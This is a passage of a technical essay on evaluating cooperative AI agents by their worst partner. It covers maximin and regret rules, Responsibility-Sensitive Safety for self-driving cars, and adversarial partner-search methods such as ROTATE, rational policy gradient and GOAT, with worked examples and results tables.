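A developer who finds that an agent fails with one partner still has to decide how much that failure should count. In the earlier example, Agent A scores 100 points with nine partners and 0 with the tenth, while Agent B scores 80 with all ten. A has the higher mean, but B has the higher minimum. Running more games with the same ten partners won't determine which agent to release, because that depends on how the developer chooses to compare them.

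### The case for a guarantee

An agent's average score depends on how common each kind of partner is, which developers rarely know before release. Knott and colleagues argue that developers can't know this, because releasing the agent changes how people behave. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, for example, people learned to avoid the route one agent always took.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes the same problem with self-driving cars. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts how often one driving program has accidents. The engineers then change the program, and with a probability of one in 100 million the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not include the drivers' reaction, because the old program never provoked it.

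People can also stop using an agent. If half the users who resemble A's tenth partner do, A's mean rises from 90 to about 95, and a developer who tracks only the mean will think the agent has improved.

The minimum provides a guarantee that holds for every mix of the tested partners. Let w_1 to w_n be the partners' shares of all encounters, which add up to 1. Then

Σ w_i J(π, p_i) ≥ Σ w_i min_j J(π, p_j) = min_j J(π, p_j)

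An agent's average score can't be lower than its lowest score. B therefore averages at least 80 with any mix of the ten partners, while A's guaranteed average is 0. No higher guarantee is possible, because a mix can consist entirely of the worst partner. Villin and colleagues use this result to show that an agent trained to do as well as possible with the worst mix also has the highest possible minimum score. Similarly, average regret can't exceed maximum regret. Neither guarantee automatically extends to partners outside the set.

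A worst-case guarantee matters most when later successes can't make up for a failure. Villin and colleagues recommend judging an agent by its minimum score when performance must not fall below a certain level, and give surgery as an example. A surgical robot's good results with nine surgeons don't make up for a patient's death with the tenth, whereas an agent that loses a soup in a cooking game can make another in the next game.

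Another argument for judging an agent by its worst partner is fairness. One person who plays ten games with A might accept one terrible game in return for nine excellent ones. If ten people play one game each, the mean is the same, but the person who has the terrible game gets nothing from A's perfect scores with the others. The philosopher John Rawls made a similar objection to adding up benefits across a society, and proposed judging its institutions by how they treat the worst-off person.

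This argument supports looking at each person's result more strongly than it supports looking only at the lowest. The tenth user would lose 80 points if A were chosen over B, which is more than the 20 points each of the others would lose if B were chosen, so the tenth user has the strongest complaint. If B scored only 10 with everyone, the others would each lose 90 points so that the tenth could gain 10. B would still have the higher minimum, but the other nine would now have the strongest complaints.

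### Maximin and minimax regret

Decision theorists call the rule that selects B *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst result is best. Wald (1950) developed it into a general method for statistics in *Statistical Decision Functions*. He measured losses instead of scores, so his version, *minimax*, makes the largest expected loss as small as possible. He compared a decision under uncertainty to a game in which Nature picks the facts and the experimenter picks a method without seeing them. Wald admitted that Nature hardly wants to cause losses, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did.

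Wald also showed that, under fairly general conditions, the minimax choice has the best average result under one particular assumption about how likely the various facts are. He called this assumption the *least favourable distribution*. In the example, A's mean falls to 80, the same as B's, when 20% of encounters are with the difficult partner. Choosing B for its minimum therefore amounts to assuming that at least 20% of encounters will be with that partner. A developer who thinks the figure is nearer 1% has good reason to reject this assumption.

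In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage objected that minimax is far too pessimistic if it counts losses that nobody could have avoided. When it does, there are problems in which no amount of evidence would change the decision. Savage therefore judged options by their regret. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option with the lowest maximum regret, which is also B.

Under minimax regret, adding a new agent can reverse the ranking of existing ones. Suppose a new agent scores 200 with each of the first nine partners and 0 with the tenth. This shows that the estimate of 100 for the best-response return with the first nine was too low. With the corrected estimate of 200, A's regret with each of them is 100 and B's is 120. A now has a lower maximum regret than B, although neither agent has changed. This reversal could not happen if the best-response returns were exact.

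### Harsanyi's objection

Rawls argued that people who didn't know what their own place in society would be would use maximin to choose its principles. The economist John Harsanyi thought this a serious mistake. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires taking a plane there. The worst result of staying is the dull job, and the worst result of flying is death in a crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker has to stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Someone who followed maximin could also never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

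Harsanyi mainly objects that a very improbable event can decide which agent wins. A wins with a minimum of 100 if the difficult partner doesn't exist, but B wins if even one encounter in a million is with that partner. Over a million encounters, B's users give up almost 20 million points in total so that one person can have 80.

Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but only when choosing the best average would have worked about as well. In the example, both rules select B if more than 20% of encounters are with the difficult partner. In that case, a developer with a reasonable idea of the percentage doesn't need maximin.

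Another of Harsanyi's examples concerns a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Under a rule that always favours the worst-off person, the doctor gives the drug to the patient with cancer. Similarly, if agents are judged by their worst partner, one that scores 11 with every partner ranks above one that scores 10 with a single partner and 100 with all the others.

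Rawls thought that sacrificing one person's interests for a greater total benefit treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that denying many people something important to give one person something trivial would even more clearly treat the many as means.

Caution can also make an agent do worse with most partners. In Villin and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the agent trained to maximize its lowest score with any partner never learned how to respond to cooperation. The researchers suggest that another agent could have matched that lowest score and done better with the other partners.

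Rawls favoured a version of the rule that breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off people, then the third worst-off if those tie too, and so on. This would help with the cook who stands in front of the serving counter. A and B both score 0 with that cook, but their next-lowest scores are 0 and 80, so B wins. But it doesn't answer Harsanyi's main objection, because everyone except the worst-off person still counts only when there is a tie.

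Maximin also gives great influence to whoever decides which partners belong in the set. Removing the tenth partner raises A's mean from 90 to 100 but its minimum from 0 to 100. A developer who leaves out a partner as too unlikely is judging probability, which maximin is supposed to make unnecessary. A defender can reply that it is easier to say who might turn up than how often each of them will. That is true of most partners but much less true of barely plausible ones, who often determine the minimum.

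### How rare and how costly a failure must be

If a fraction q of encounters are with the difficult partner, A's mean is 100(1 − q) and B's is 80. A has the higher mean until q reaches 20%. This calculation treats a failure as a game without points. If each failure instead costs 1,000 points, A's mean is

100(1 − q) − 1,000q = 100 − 1,100q

which equals 80 when q is 20/1,100, or about 1.8%.

More generally, if A's advantage with an ordinary partner is g and B's advantage with the difficult one is L, their means are equal when the share of difficult partners, q, is g/(g + L). The table lists this break-even share for several penalties for failure. The last column shows how many randomly chosen users a developer would have to test, without finding a difficult one, to be 95% confident that the true share is below break-even.

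| A's score with the difficult partner | Break-even share | Users to test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14 |
| −100 | 10% | 29 |
| −1,000 | 1.8% | 164 |
| −10,000 | 0.2% | 1,512 |

Supporters of average-case evaluation can reply that the score should account for harm. If the developer gives a terrible failure a very low score, the average will reflect it. People reason similarly when they decide to fly somewhere for a better job. They consider death far worse than staying in a dull job, but they also consider a crash very unlikely.

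This is a good reply when the losses are small. If a failure means only a game without soup, 14 random users are enough to justify choosing A, as long as the developer can recognise a difficult partner from their games. If a failure loses 10,000 points, the developer would need far more people than took part in any study of human players described so far.

Defenders of the guarantee answer that nobody knows how many points a failure loses or how often difficult partners appear. Suppose a developer believes that a failure loses about 1,000 points and that between 0.5% and 5% of encounters are with a difficult partner. A's mean is then 94.5 if the frequency is 0.5% and 45 if it is 5%, so the estimate doesn't settle whether A is better than B. A is better only if a failure loses less than 300 points at the higher frequency, or less than 3,900 at the lower one. Harsanyi's traveller can look up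 how often planes crash, but there is no such record for a new AI agent.

A supporter of the average can still argue that the right choice depends on how common difficult partners are, even if the developer refuses to estimate it. A developer who releases A to get the higher average is betting that difficult partners are rarer than the break-even share. Savage came to prefer assigning probabilities even when the evidence is thin, and by 1961 he called the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

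However, someone who has to guess both numbers can justify either agent. A developer who wants to release A can choose a low frequency and a small loss without contradicting any test result. The calculation is still useful because it shows other people which assumptions the decision depends on.

### Rules between the average and the minimum

A tail average is the average result over the worst fraction α of an agent's encounters, which gives bad results extra weight without letting a very rare one decide the comparison. If difficult encounters make up a fraction q of the total, and q is no larger than α, A's tail average is 100(1 − q/α). This is higher than B's 80 when q is below 0.2α. Averaging over the worst fifth lowers the break-even share of difficult encounters to 4%, from 20% under the ordinary average. If the difficult partner turns up once in a million encounters, A still scores higher,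 so this rule avoids Harsanyi's objection.

Evaluators can also calculate a tail average by finding the mix of partners that gives the lowest average score, with each partner's weight limited to 1/α times its original value. With ten equally common partners and α = 0.2, the tenth partner's weight can rise from 10% to 50%. A's average with the resulting mix is 50, the same as the mean of its two lowest scores. A tail average therefore guarantees a minimum average score, but only for mixes within this limit, and there is no obvious way to choose α.

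Another option is to set a minimum standard and choose the agent with the best average among those that meet it. Wald discusses a similar rule for cases where one type of error can kill people and another can only lose money. The experimenter first limits the risk of the deadly error, then makes the remaining risk as small as possible.

Suppose Agent C scores 92 with each of the first nine partners and 60 with the tenth, for a mean of 88.8. An evaluator who requires at least 50 points with every partner and then compares means would reject A and choose C over B. Choosing by the mean alone would favour A, and choosing by the minimum alone would favour B.

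This rule suits developers who can say what result would be unacceptable but can't quantify how bad it would be. It has a sharp cut-off, so an agent that scores 49 with one partner fails however well it does with everyone else. Every agent would also fail if there were a partner with whom none could score, so it is better to express the standard as a share of the best response's return with each partner. C reaches 67% of that return with its worst partner.

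A developer with a rough estimate of the mix of partners can instead choose the agent with the best mean under the worst mix near that estimate. If the difficult partner makes up an estimated 10% of encounters, give or take five percentage points, the worst case is 15%. A's mean is then 85, so A wins. If the estimate could be wrong by 15 points, the worst case is 25%, A's mean is 75, and B wins. Villin and colleagues mention this approach but consider every possible mix for simplicity. The rule is the same as choosing by the average when the margin of error is zero, and the same as maximin when the margin is unlimited. Research on users can help settle the choice by narrowing the margin.

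When people disagree about how common difficult partners are, they can choose the agent that minimizes the largest loss any of them expects. Savage defended minimax regret as a rule for groups on these grounds. Suppose one expert thinks 5% of partners are difficult and another thinks 40%. The first expects choosing agent B over agent A to lose 15 points on average, and the second expects choosing A over B to lose 20. B is the better compromise, but if the second expert lowered the estimate to 30%, the expected loss from choosing A would fall to 10 points, making A the better compromise.

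When an agent's failures could injure someone, a minimum standard is probably the easiest of these rules to defend, because people can judge whether a result is acceptable without knowing how often it will happen. They still have to agree which partners the standard should cover.

### Reasonable worst cases on the road

Drivers constantly have to coordinate with strangers, and no car can be safe with all of them. On a busy motorway, a car surrounded by others can't stop every one of them from hitting it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that it could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot.

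Relying on average accident rates is also difficult. "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" estimates that human driving causes about one death per million hours, and predicts that society will expect one per billion hours from self-driving cars. Testing whether a car meets that rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving at 30 miles per hour, and engineers might have to start again after any change to the software.

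The driving-technology company Mobileye developed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which draws on the legal duty of care. Under that duty, drivers must allow for reasonable mistakes by others, but not for everything that is physically possible. RSS amounts to a worst-case rule limited to partners who make only reasonable mistakes.

One of its rules sets the distance a car must keep from the car in front:

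d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)}

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the time the rear car needs to respond.
- a is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least it will brake afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking, the third is the distance it then needs to come to a stop, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. For example, suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is one second, a is 2 m/s² and b_min is 4 m/s². If b_max is 8 m/s², the safe distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25, or 56.5 metres.

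If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must keep its acceleration within the limit during the response time, then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or roll backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proves that the model prevents collisions with the car in front, using software for constructing formal proofs.

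The full model has rules for cutting in, right of way and poor visibility. It guarantees that a car will never cause an accident, but the car can still be in one. A crash the car could not have prevented doesn't count as its failure, much as a partner nobody can work with adds nothing to an agent's regret.

b_max sets the worst behavior assumed of the driver in front, and so affects the safe distance in the example.

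| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48 metres |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 metres |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 metres |
| Unlimited | 81.5 metres |

If the car assumed no limit on how hard other vehicles can brake, it would have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stopped, and traffic could not flow normally. But if the assumed limit is low, the proof fails whenever somebody brakes harder than that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values.

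Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the model in a joint project with Intel, whose test cars used it. They point out that a car can't determine how well the car in front brakes, because that car's owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres. It may not be able to determine its own braking ability either, which depends on wear and on the road's slope and surface. If engineers in the example set b_min to 1 m/s² to allow for an icy hill, the safe distance would grow to 238 metres. Koopman and colleagues doubt that anyone would want a car that always allows for the worst conditions. They also warn that using a "worst" value that might sometimes be exceeded merely hides the uncertainty.

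They propose dividing driving conditions into narrow categories and proving what is safe within each one. The car then has to identify which category it is in, and the remaining uncertainty is whether it has done so correctly. Developers of other agents could try something similar by guaranteeing a minimum score with each type of partner and measuring how reliably the agent recognises the type.

Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the distance formula misses. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² but the front car at only 4 m/s². With a one-second response time and no acceleration, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop in a shorter distance. But the gap shrinks by 4 metres before the rear car has slowed to the front car's speed, so the cars collide unless they start at least that far apart.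 The original proof assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, while Koopman and colleagues' corrected formula covers both situations.

Another criticism, made in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), is that the model can assign responsibility wrongly when a driver breaks one of its rules in a way that helps other people.

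The model is still used despite these criticisms. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes it as widely adopted but its safe distances as too cautious for generating difficult test situations, and replaces them with shorter ones.

The engineering association IEEE has turned the general idea into a standard, IEEE 2846, that doesn't depend on any particular model. The standard, published in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in a given set of scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) uses the example of a pedestrian beside the road, and asks whether a driver would really expect that person to jump into the traffic at any moment. The working group notes that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction and doesn't guarantee that a vehicle is safe overall.

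IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment to IEEE 2846 that adds scenarios and types of road user. A separate guide from April 2025 explains how to apply the standard's assumptions, including how to choose numerical values. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes IEEE 2846 among the current safety standards, alongside one for malfunctions and another for hazards that arise when everything works as designed.

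The group's eight active voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators attend occasionally as observers. The industry therefore has most of the influence over which behaviour the standard treats as foreseeable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to have the final say on these limits.

UN Regulation 157 uses a "careful and competent" human driver as a standard for what a car should be able to handle, and researchers have built several models of such a driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, count a simulated collision as the self-driving car's failure only if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. This resembles judging an agent by regret, with a competent driver as the benchmark instead of the best response.

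The reference model from the UN regulation would have avoided 88.7% of the same collisions, a Japanese reference model 79.7%, and a third, RSS, 97.1%. All three would have avoided 73.8%, and none would have avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether the car was at fault depends on which model the evaluator uses.

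## Defining and finding the worst plausible partner

Carmakers can consult a published standard on what other drivers might reasonably do. Developers of most other cooperative agents have no such standard, so researchers search for bad partners by freezing the agent and training a second program, the *adversary*, to be its partner. The adversary gets more reward when the agent gets less.

In Go, this search exposes real weaknesses, because opponents are supposed to make each other lose. In the soup kitchen, the adversary can stand in front of the serving counter, so good and bad agents alike score zero. Training with this partner doesn't help, because nothing the agent does changes the score.

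Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, ran an unrestricted search for the worst partner in a game where two players collect red or green coins and score if their colours match. All seven agents they tested scored 0, including four that had learned to play the game, because the adversarial partner had stopped collecting coins.

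They explain the problem with a game like this one, in which the agent chooses a row and the partner a column:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted adversary always plays E. If E is forbidden, the worst partner depends on the agent. An agent that always plays A does worst with a partner that plays D, and can improve by sometimes playing B. If it chooses between A and B at random, it averages one half with any partner that doesn't play E. Searching for the worst partner is useful only if some rule excludes E, and researchers disagree about what that rule should be.

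### Combining a competence threshold with regret

A *competence threshold* sets a minimum return, K, and admits a partner only if the best response to that partner can earn at least that much. Stone and colleagues' minimum team score had the same purpose. Any threshold above zero excludes the cook at the serving counter. But if the adversary still tries to minimize the agent's return, it will tend to choose the weakest partner the threshold allows, even if the agent plays well with that partner.

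Maximizing regret instead directs the search to partners with whom the agent could do much better. On its own, however, regret can also favour a nearly useless partner, as an example in *ROTATE* shows:

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 5 | 1 |
| **Agent plays B** | 5 | 0 |

With a partner that plays X, every agent earns 5 and has no regret. With a partner that plays Y, an agent that plays B has a regret of 1. The search therefore selects Y, although no agent can earn more than 1 with that partner.

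ROTATE's simplest remedy is to reward the adversary for regret plus its best response's return multiplied by a weight, λ:

regret + λ × best-response return

The paper's first theorem gives the weight needed to guarantee a given level of competence. Let R_max be the highest return that any partner can reach with its best response, and R_min the lowest return that any partner can inflict on the agent. A partner that maximizes the formula has a best-response return of at least K if

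λ ≥ (K − R_min) / (R_max − K)

If the maximum is 100, the minimum is 0 and the threshold is 80, λ must be at least 80/20, or 4.

To see why, consider a partner with a best-response return of 100. Regret is never negative, so this partner is worth at least 4 × 100, or 400, to the adversary, even if the agent does perfectly with it. A partner with a best-response return of 60 can cause a regret of at most 60, so it is worth at most 60 + 4 × 60, or 300. The adversary will therefore choose the more capable partner. A less capable partner would need a best-response return of at least 80 to be worth 400, since 80 + 4 × 80 is 400.

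A threshold of 90 requires a weight of 9, and a threshold of 95 requires a weight of 19. As the weight grows, the adversary gains less from finding the agent's weaknesses and more from cooking well. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the partner with the highest possible value, but training may not find it.

### A robot that stops for good

A partner can pass this competence test and still make success impossible later in the game. *ROTATE* gives the example of a robot chef in a narrow corridor kitchen. The robot cooks well until its partner comes too close even once, then makes a safety stop that blocks the kitchen for the rest of the game, so nobody can finish a soup. An agent playing the best response to this robot keeps its distance and never triggers the stop, so the robot passes a test that measures only returns from the start of the game.

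*Sabotage* is behaviour like this, which from some point on makes success impossible for anyone paired with the partner. The competence term doesn't discourage it. Suppose the best response earns 100 with the robot and the agent earns 60. With a weight of 4, the robot's value is (100 − 60) + 4 × 100 = 440. If the robot learns to stop when approached and the agent's return drops to 10, the robot's value rises to (100 − 10) + 4 × 100 = 490.

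*ROTATE* uses the word "sabotage" to describe a partner's training objective rather than its behaviour. By this definition, a robot that ruins a game by stopping is not sabotaging it if an engineer programmed the stop to protect people, because nobody rewarded the robot for ruining the game.

To remove the incentive, ROTATE measures regret and competence from situations throughout the game. The robot plays with the agent until a random moment, when the best response takes the agent's place. If the robot has already stopped, the best response earns nothing from then on, which lowers the adversary's reward.

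ROTATE also does the reverse, starting games with the best response and then switching to the agent. This discourages secret handshakes, in which a partner cooperates fully with anyone who has given a certain signal and works against everyone else. The full objective is

2 × E_both[regret] + λ₁ × E_agent[best-response return] + λ₂ × E_best[best-response return]

E_agent averages over situations that arise when the partner plays with the agent, and E_best averages over those that arise when the partner plays with the best response. E_both draws equally from each group.

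A second theorem gives a similar guarantee for this objective. If the highest and lowest possible averages were again 100 and 0, λ₁ and λ₂ would have to add up to 8 to guarantee an average of 80. But the guarantee covers only the average over situations, so a partner could still be useless in a few of them.

The researchers tested the change in a game of up to five rounds. Each player chooses H, T or S in every round. H and T offer two ways to cooperate, while S costs the team a point and ends the game at once. The game can still be going after any of 341 possible histories. When the adversary maximized regret only from the start of the game, its partners almost always chose S next in more than a third of these histories, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

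Adding a competence term to the regret from the start helped less. Even with a weight of 5, the average probability of choosing S was 0.21. In the full objective, a λ₁ of 3 was enough to reduce it to zero without λ₂.

### How ROTATE alternates between partner and agent

ROTATE uses the search to train an agent as well as to find its weaknesses:

1. Freeze the agent. Train a new partner and its best response from scratch, using the objective above.
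2. Add the new partner to a collection of all the partners generated so far.
3. Freeze the partners. Train the agent with partners drawn from the collection, each with the same probability.
4. Return to step 1.

Keeping old partners in training stops the agent from forgetting how to work with them. Otherwise, it could learn to circle clockwise for one partner, switch to anticlockwise for the next, and keep alternating. Agents trained without old partners did worse on every task except Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work alone.

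Drawing these partners evenly makes sense even though the aim is to do well with the worst one. Some regret is unavoidable, as with the clockwise and anticlockwise partners in the simplified ring kitchen, so an agent that practised mainly with whichever partner caused the most regret could spend most of its training on a conflict it can't resolve.

Sampling past partners evenly still leaves the agent under pressure to improve, because the adversary can produce another partner with the same convention if the agent still can't handle it. The researchers acknowledge that concentrating on the worst past partners might improve the agent's worst score, but they worry it could also cause cycling and forgetting.

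### ROTATE's worst scores

The researchers compared ROTATE with six other methods on the food-gathering game and the five standard kitchens. Each task had 9 to 13 test partners, including self-play agents, hand-written programs and agents from BRDiv, a method that generates partners that need different best responses. Each agent played 64 games with every partner. ROTATE had the highest mean on every task except Asymmetric Advantages.

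The appendix gives each method's lowest normalised return with any test partner.

| Task | ROTATE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Food gathering | 0.79 | 0.78 (CoMeDi) |
| Cramped Room | 0.34 | 0.28 (Minimax Return) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.56 | 0.64 (Minimax Return) |
| Counter Circuit | 0.39 | 0.38 (PAIRED) |
| Coordination Ring | 0.42 | 0.33 (PAIRED) |
| Forced Coordination | 0.47 | 0.43 (BRDiv) |

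Minimax Return trains partners only to lower the agent's return. PAIRED trains the agent, the partner and the partner's best response at the same time.

ROTATE's lead over the next-best method is small on several tasks, and the confidence intervals overlap in the food-gathering game, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. But no other method did well on every task. In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi and ROTATE had similar mean returns (112 and 116), but with their worst partners, CoMeDi reached 0.28 of the best response's return and ROTATE reached 0.42.

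Even the better scores were far below the maximum. In Cramped Room, ROTATE lost about two-thirds of the achievable points with its worst partner. All the test partners were programs that the researchers had chosen for their competence.

The researchers also paired the agents with programs that imitate human players. ROTATE's normalised return was at least 0.61 in every kitchen, while every other method fell below that in at least one. CoMeDi, for example, scored 0.86 in Cramped Room but 0.43 in Asymmetric Advantages.

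### What the search produced

An inspection of the partners generated in Counter Circuit found six conventions. Some partners specialized in passing onions across the counter, one received onions and did the rest of the work, and others worked mostly alone. None of them blocked the kitchen or hoarded ingredients.

The researchers also looked for handshakes by making each partner's best response act at random more and more often. If a partner punished any departure from its preferred routine, the return would drop suddenly. In Counter Circuit, the average return fell gradually, from 141 with no random actions to 102 when half were random.

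In the food-gathering game, however, 2 of the 30 generated partners stood idle and scored zero with everyone. The theorems rule out such partners only if the training succeeds.

Estimating regret was also difficult. For five partners in Counter Circuit, the researchers trained new best responses for twice as long as the originals. The new ones earned only 0.9 points more on average, but 23 points more with one partner and 29 points less with another. Regret in this kitchen peaked at 25 to 50 points during training, so errors of this size could change which partner looks worst.

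In Asymmetric Advantages, the estimated regret stayed negative after the eighth round of training. True regret can't be negative, so the new best responses did worse than the agent they were supposed to outperform. The researchers suggest that the agent had become more robust and that the best responses had too little time to learn.

The strongest evidence that regret must be measured throughout the game comes from the small game designed to allow sabotage. On four of the six main tasks, adding a competence term to regret measured only from the start of the game narrowed the gap to the full method. Developers may need the full method's more complicated objective mainly in tasks where a partner can easily do irreversible damage.

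### Partners that are rational towards someone

Lauffer and colleagues instead require the adversary to be *rational*, meaning that it is a best response to at least one possible partner. For example, a cook who circles anticlockwise is rational, because that is the best choice when the other cook does the same.

This rule can exclude a partner that a competence threshold would admit. Lauffer and colleagues give this example:

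| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

D is worse than C whatever the agent does, so a rational partner never plays it. But a partner that plays D can still earn 0.9 when paired with the agent that responds best to it, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.8.

Suppose the agent plays B. D then causes a regret of 1.9, while C causes a regret of 1. Under ROTATE's simpler objective with a weight of 4, D scores 1.9 + 4 × 0.9 = 5.5 and C scores 1 + 4 × 1 = 5. The adversary therefore chooses D, giving up a little of its own best possible return to make the agent's result much worse.

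It would be impractical to check every possible partner to see whether the adversary is a best response to one of them. *Rational policy gradient*, the training method that Lauffer and colleagues developed, uses an extra program called a *manipulator* instead:

1. The adversary plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and learns to earn as much as possible with it.
2. The manipulator calculates how its own play will change what the adversary learns.
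3. It adjusts its play so that the adversary's new habits will lower the score of the agent under test.
4. When training ends, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary.

The adversary never gets a reward for making anyone fail. It also practises a little with the agent under test, so that it doesn't fail merely because the agent is unfamiliar.

In Cramped Room, this search found a partner that reduced a self-play agent's return from 240 to 4.6. The agent had learned a convention in which both cooks move round each other clockwise, but the partner had learned to go anticlockwise, so they blocked each other for almost the whole game. In Gessler and colleagues' experiment, separately trained agents averaged 257 together in the same kitchen, so ordinary cross-play can miss a severe failure that a search finds.

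A search can also miss failures. The next table gives the scores of three agents in a version of the coin game where players can't see each other's position. Each agent faced an unrestricted adversary, a rational adversary that tried to lower the agent's return, and a rational adversary that tried to raise the agent's regret.

| Agent | End of training | Unrestricted | Rational, lowers return | Rational, raises regret |
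|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Trained with rational adversaries that lower return | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Trained with rational adversaries that raise regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The search for high regret shows that the self-play agent was the least robust of the three, but a developer who ran only the search for low returns would conclude that it was the most robust. A good score against an adversary may mean only that the search failed, so developers should run several kinds of search and report the lowest score.

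Lauffer and colleagues also found sabotage among partners from CoMeDi, even though that method includes a safeguard against it. In Cramped Room, CoMeDi's agents earned 220 with their own partners and 2 with each other. Videos showed them standing in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody else could use it, although they had appeared to learn very different ways of cooking. With the rationality rule, agents earned 240 both with their own partners and with each other.

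Sabotage matters for testing as well as training. *JaxAHT* describes CoMeDi, one of the training methods it compares, as designed to avoid sabotage. If a benchmark used partners that block unfamiliar agents, a low score with them would be weak evidence about the agent being tested. Normalising by the best response's score wouldn't correct for this, because the best response could avoid being blocked.

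Taken literally, the rationality rule still admits the cook who blocks the serving counter. If that cook's partner also blocks the counter, the team scores zero whatever the cook does, so every policy, including blocking, is a best response. Requiring the pair to earn some minimum return together would rule this out.

The robot chef also satisfies the rule, as long as its cooking is the best possible with someone who keeps clear of it. *ROTATE* makes the same general point, that a partner can be a best response to someone and still sabotage situations that this person never causes. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that their training method always produces a rational adversary.

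### Partners drawn from a model of observed play

Another approach is to learn from records of cooperative games how partners behave, and let the adversary choose only partners like those. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents GAMMA, which provides a model that can be used this way.

GAMMA's model has two parts. An encoder condenses the record of a game into a short list of numbers describing how one player behaved. A decoder uses those numbers and what has happened so far in a new game to predict the player's next action. Once trained, the decoder can act as a partner. Changing the numbers changes the partner's style, and numbers between those of two known players produce a mixture of their habits.

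GAMMA trains an agent with partners that a model generates from randomly drawn numbers. Liang and colleagues tested the resulting agents with 80 people recruited online. One test kitchen, Multi-Strategy Counter, is a version of Counter Circuit where players can cook onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. In that kitchen, an agent trained directly with a varied population of programs scored 64, while an agent trained with GAMMA's model of the same population scored 88.

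GOAT replaces the random choice of partners with a search. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, describe how each round works:

1. The adversary receives random numbers and changes them into a new list of 16 numbers.
2. The frozen decoder turns the list into a partner.
3. The partner plays with a copy of itself and with the agent. The difference between the two returns is the estimated regret.
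4. The adversary learns to increase this difference, and the agent learns to reduce it.

The adversary can choose which partner to imitate, but it can't give that partner new behaviors. This should prevent it from inventing a handshake or a deliberate blockade that no player in the records used.

The frozen model alone isn't enough, because the records include weak players. When Chaudhary and colleagues had the adversary minimize the agent's return instead of maximizing regret, it converged on a small group of low-scoring partners, including one that stood still in a corner. The agent trained with these partners did much worse with a human proxy. When the adversary maximized regret, it moved from one style of partner to another as the agent improved.

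However, GOAT can miss partners that the agent fails with, because it estimates regret using the partner's return with a copy of itself instead of the best response's return. Suppose a cook only puts onions in the pot. Two such cooks never serve any soup, so they score 0. If the agent also scores 0 with this cook, the estimated regret is 0, even if a partner that served the soup would score 140. The adversary therefore has no incentive to choose this cook, even though the agent fails completely with it.

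Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT with 40 people in two kitchens. Each person played one round with an agent from each of six methods. In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT's agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from those of GAMMA or Maximum Entropy Population-based training. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to all three being close to the best possible score.

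The gain in the harder kitchen is large but calls for caution. One of the p-values is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is hard to obtain from 40 people unless the analysis treats related measurements as independent. The comparison also leaves out the version of GAMMA that did best in the earlier study. That version used a small set of human games to make its partners more like people.

The significance tests compare average scores, so they don't show whether GOAT improved the worst result. Even if its agent had done well with all 40 people, it could still fail with up to 7% of users, at 95% confidence.

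### Plausible partners that the restrictions exclude

The restrictions exclude the cook at the serving counter, except for the loophole in the rationality rule. They differ in which other partners they exclude. The table uses a threshold of 80% of the highest possible return.

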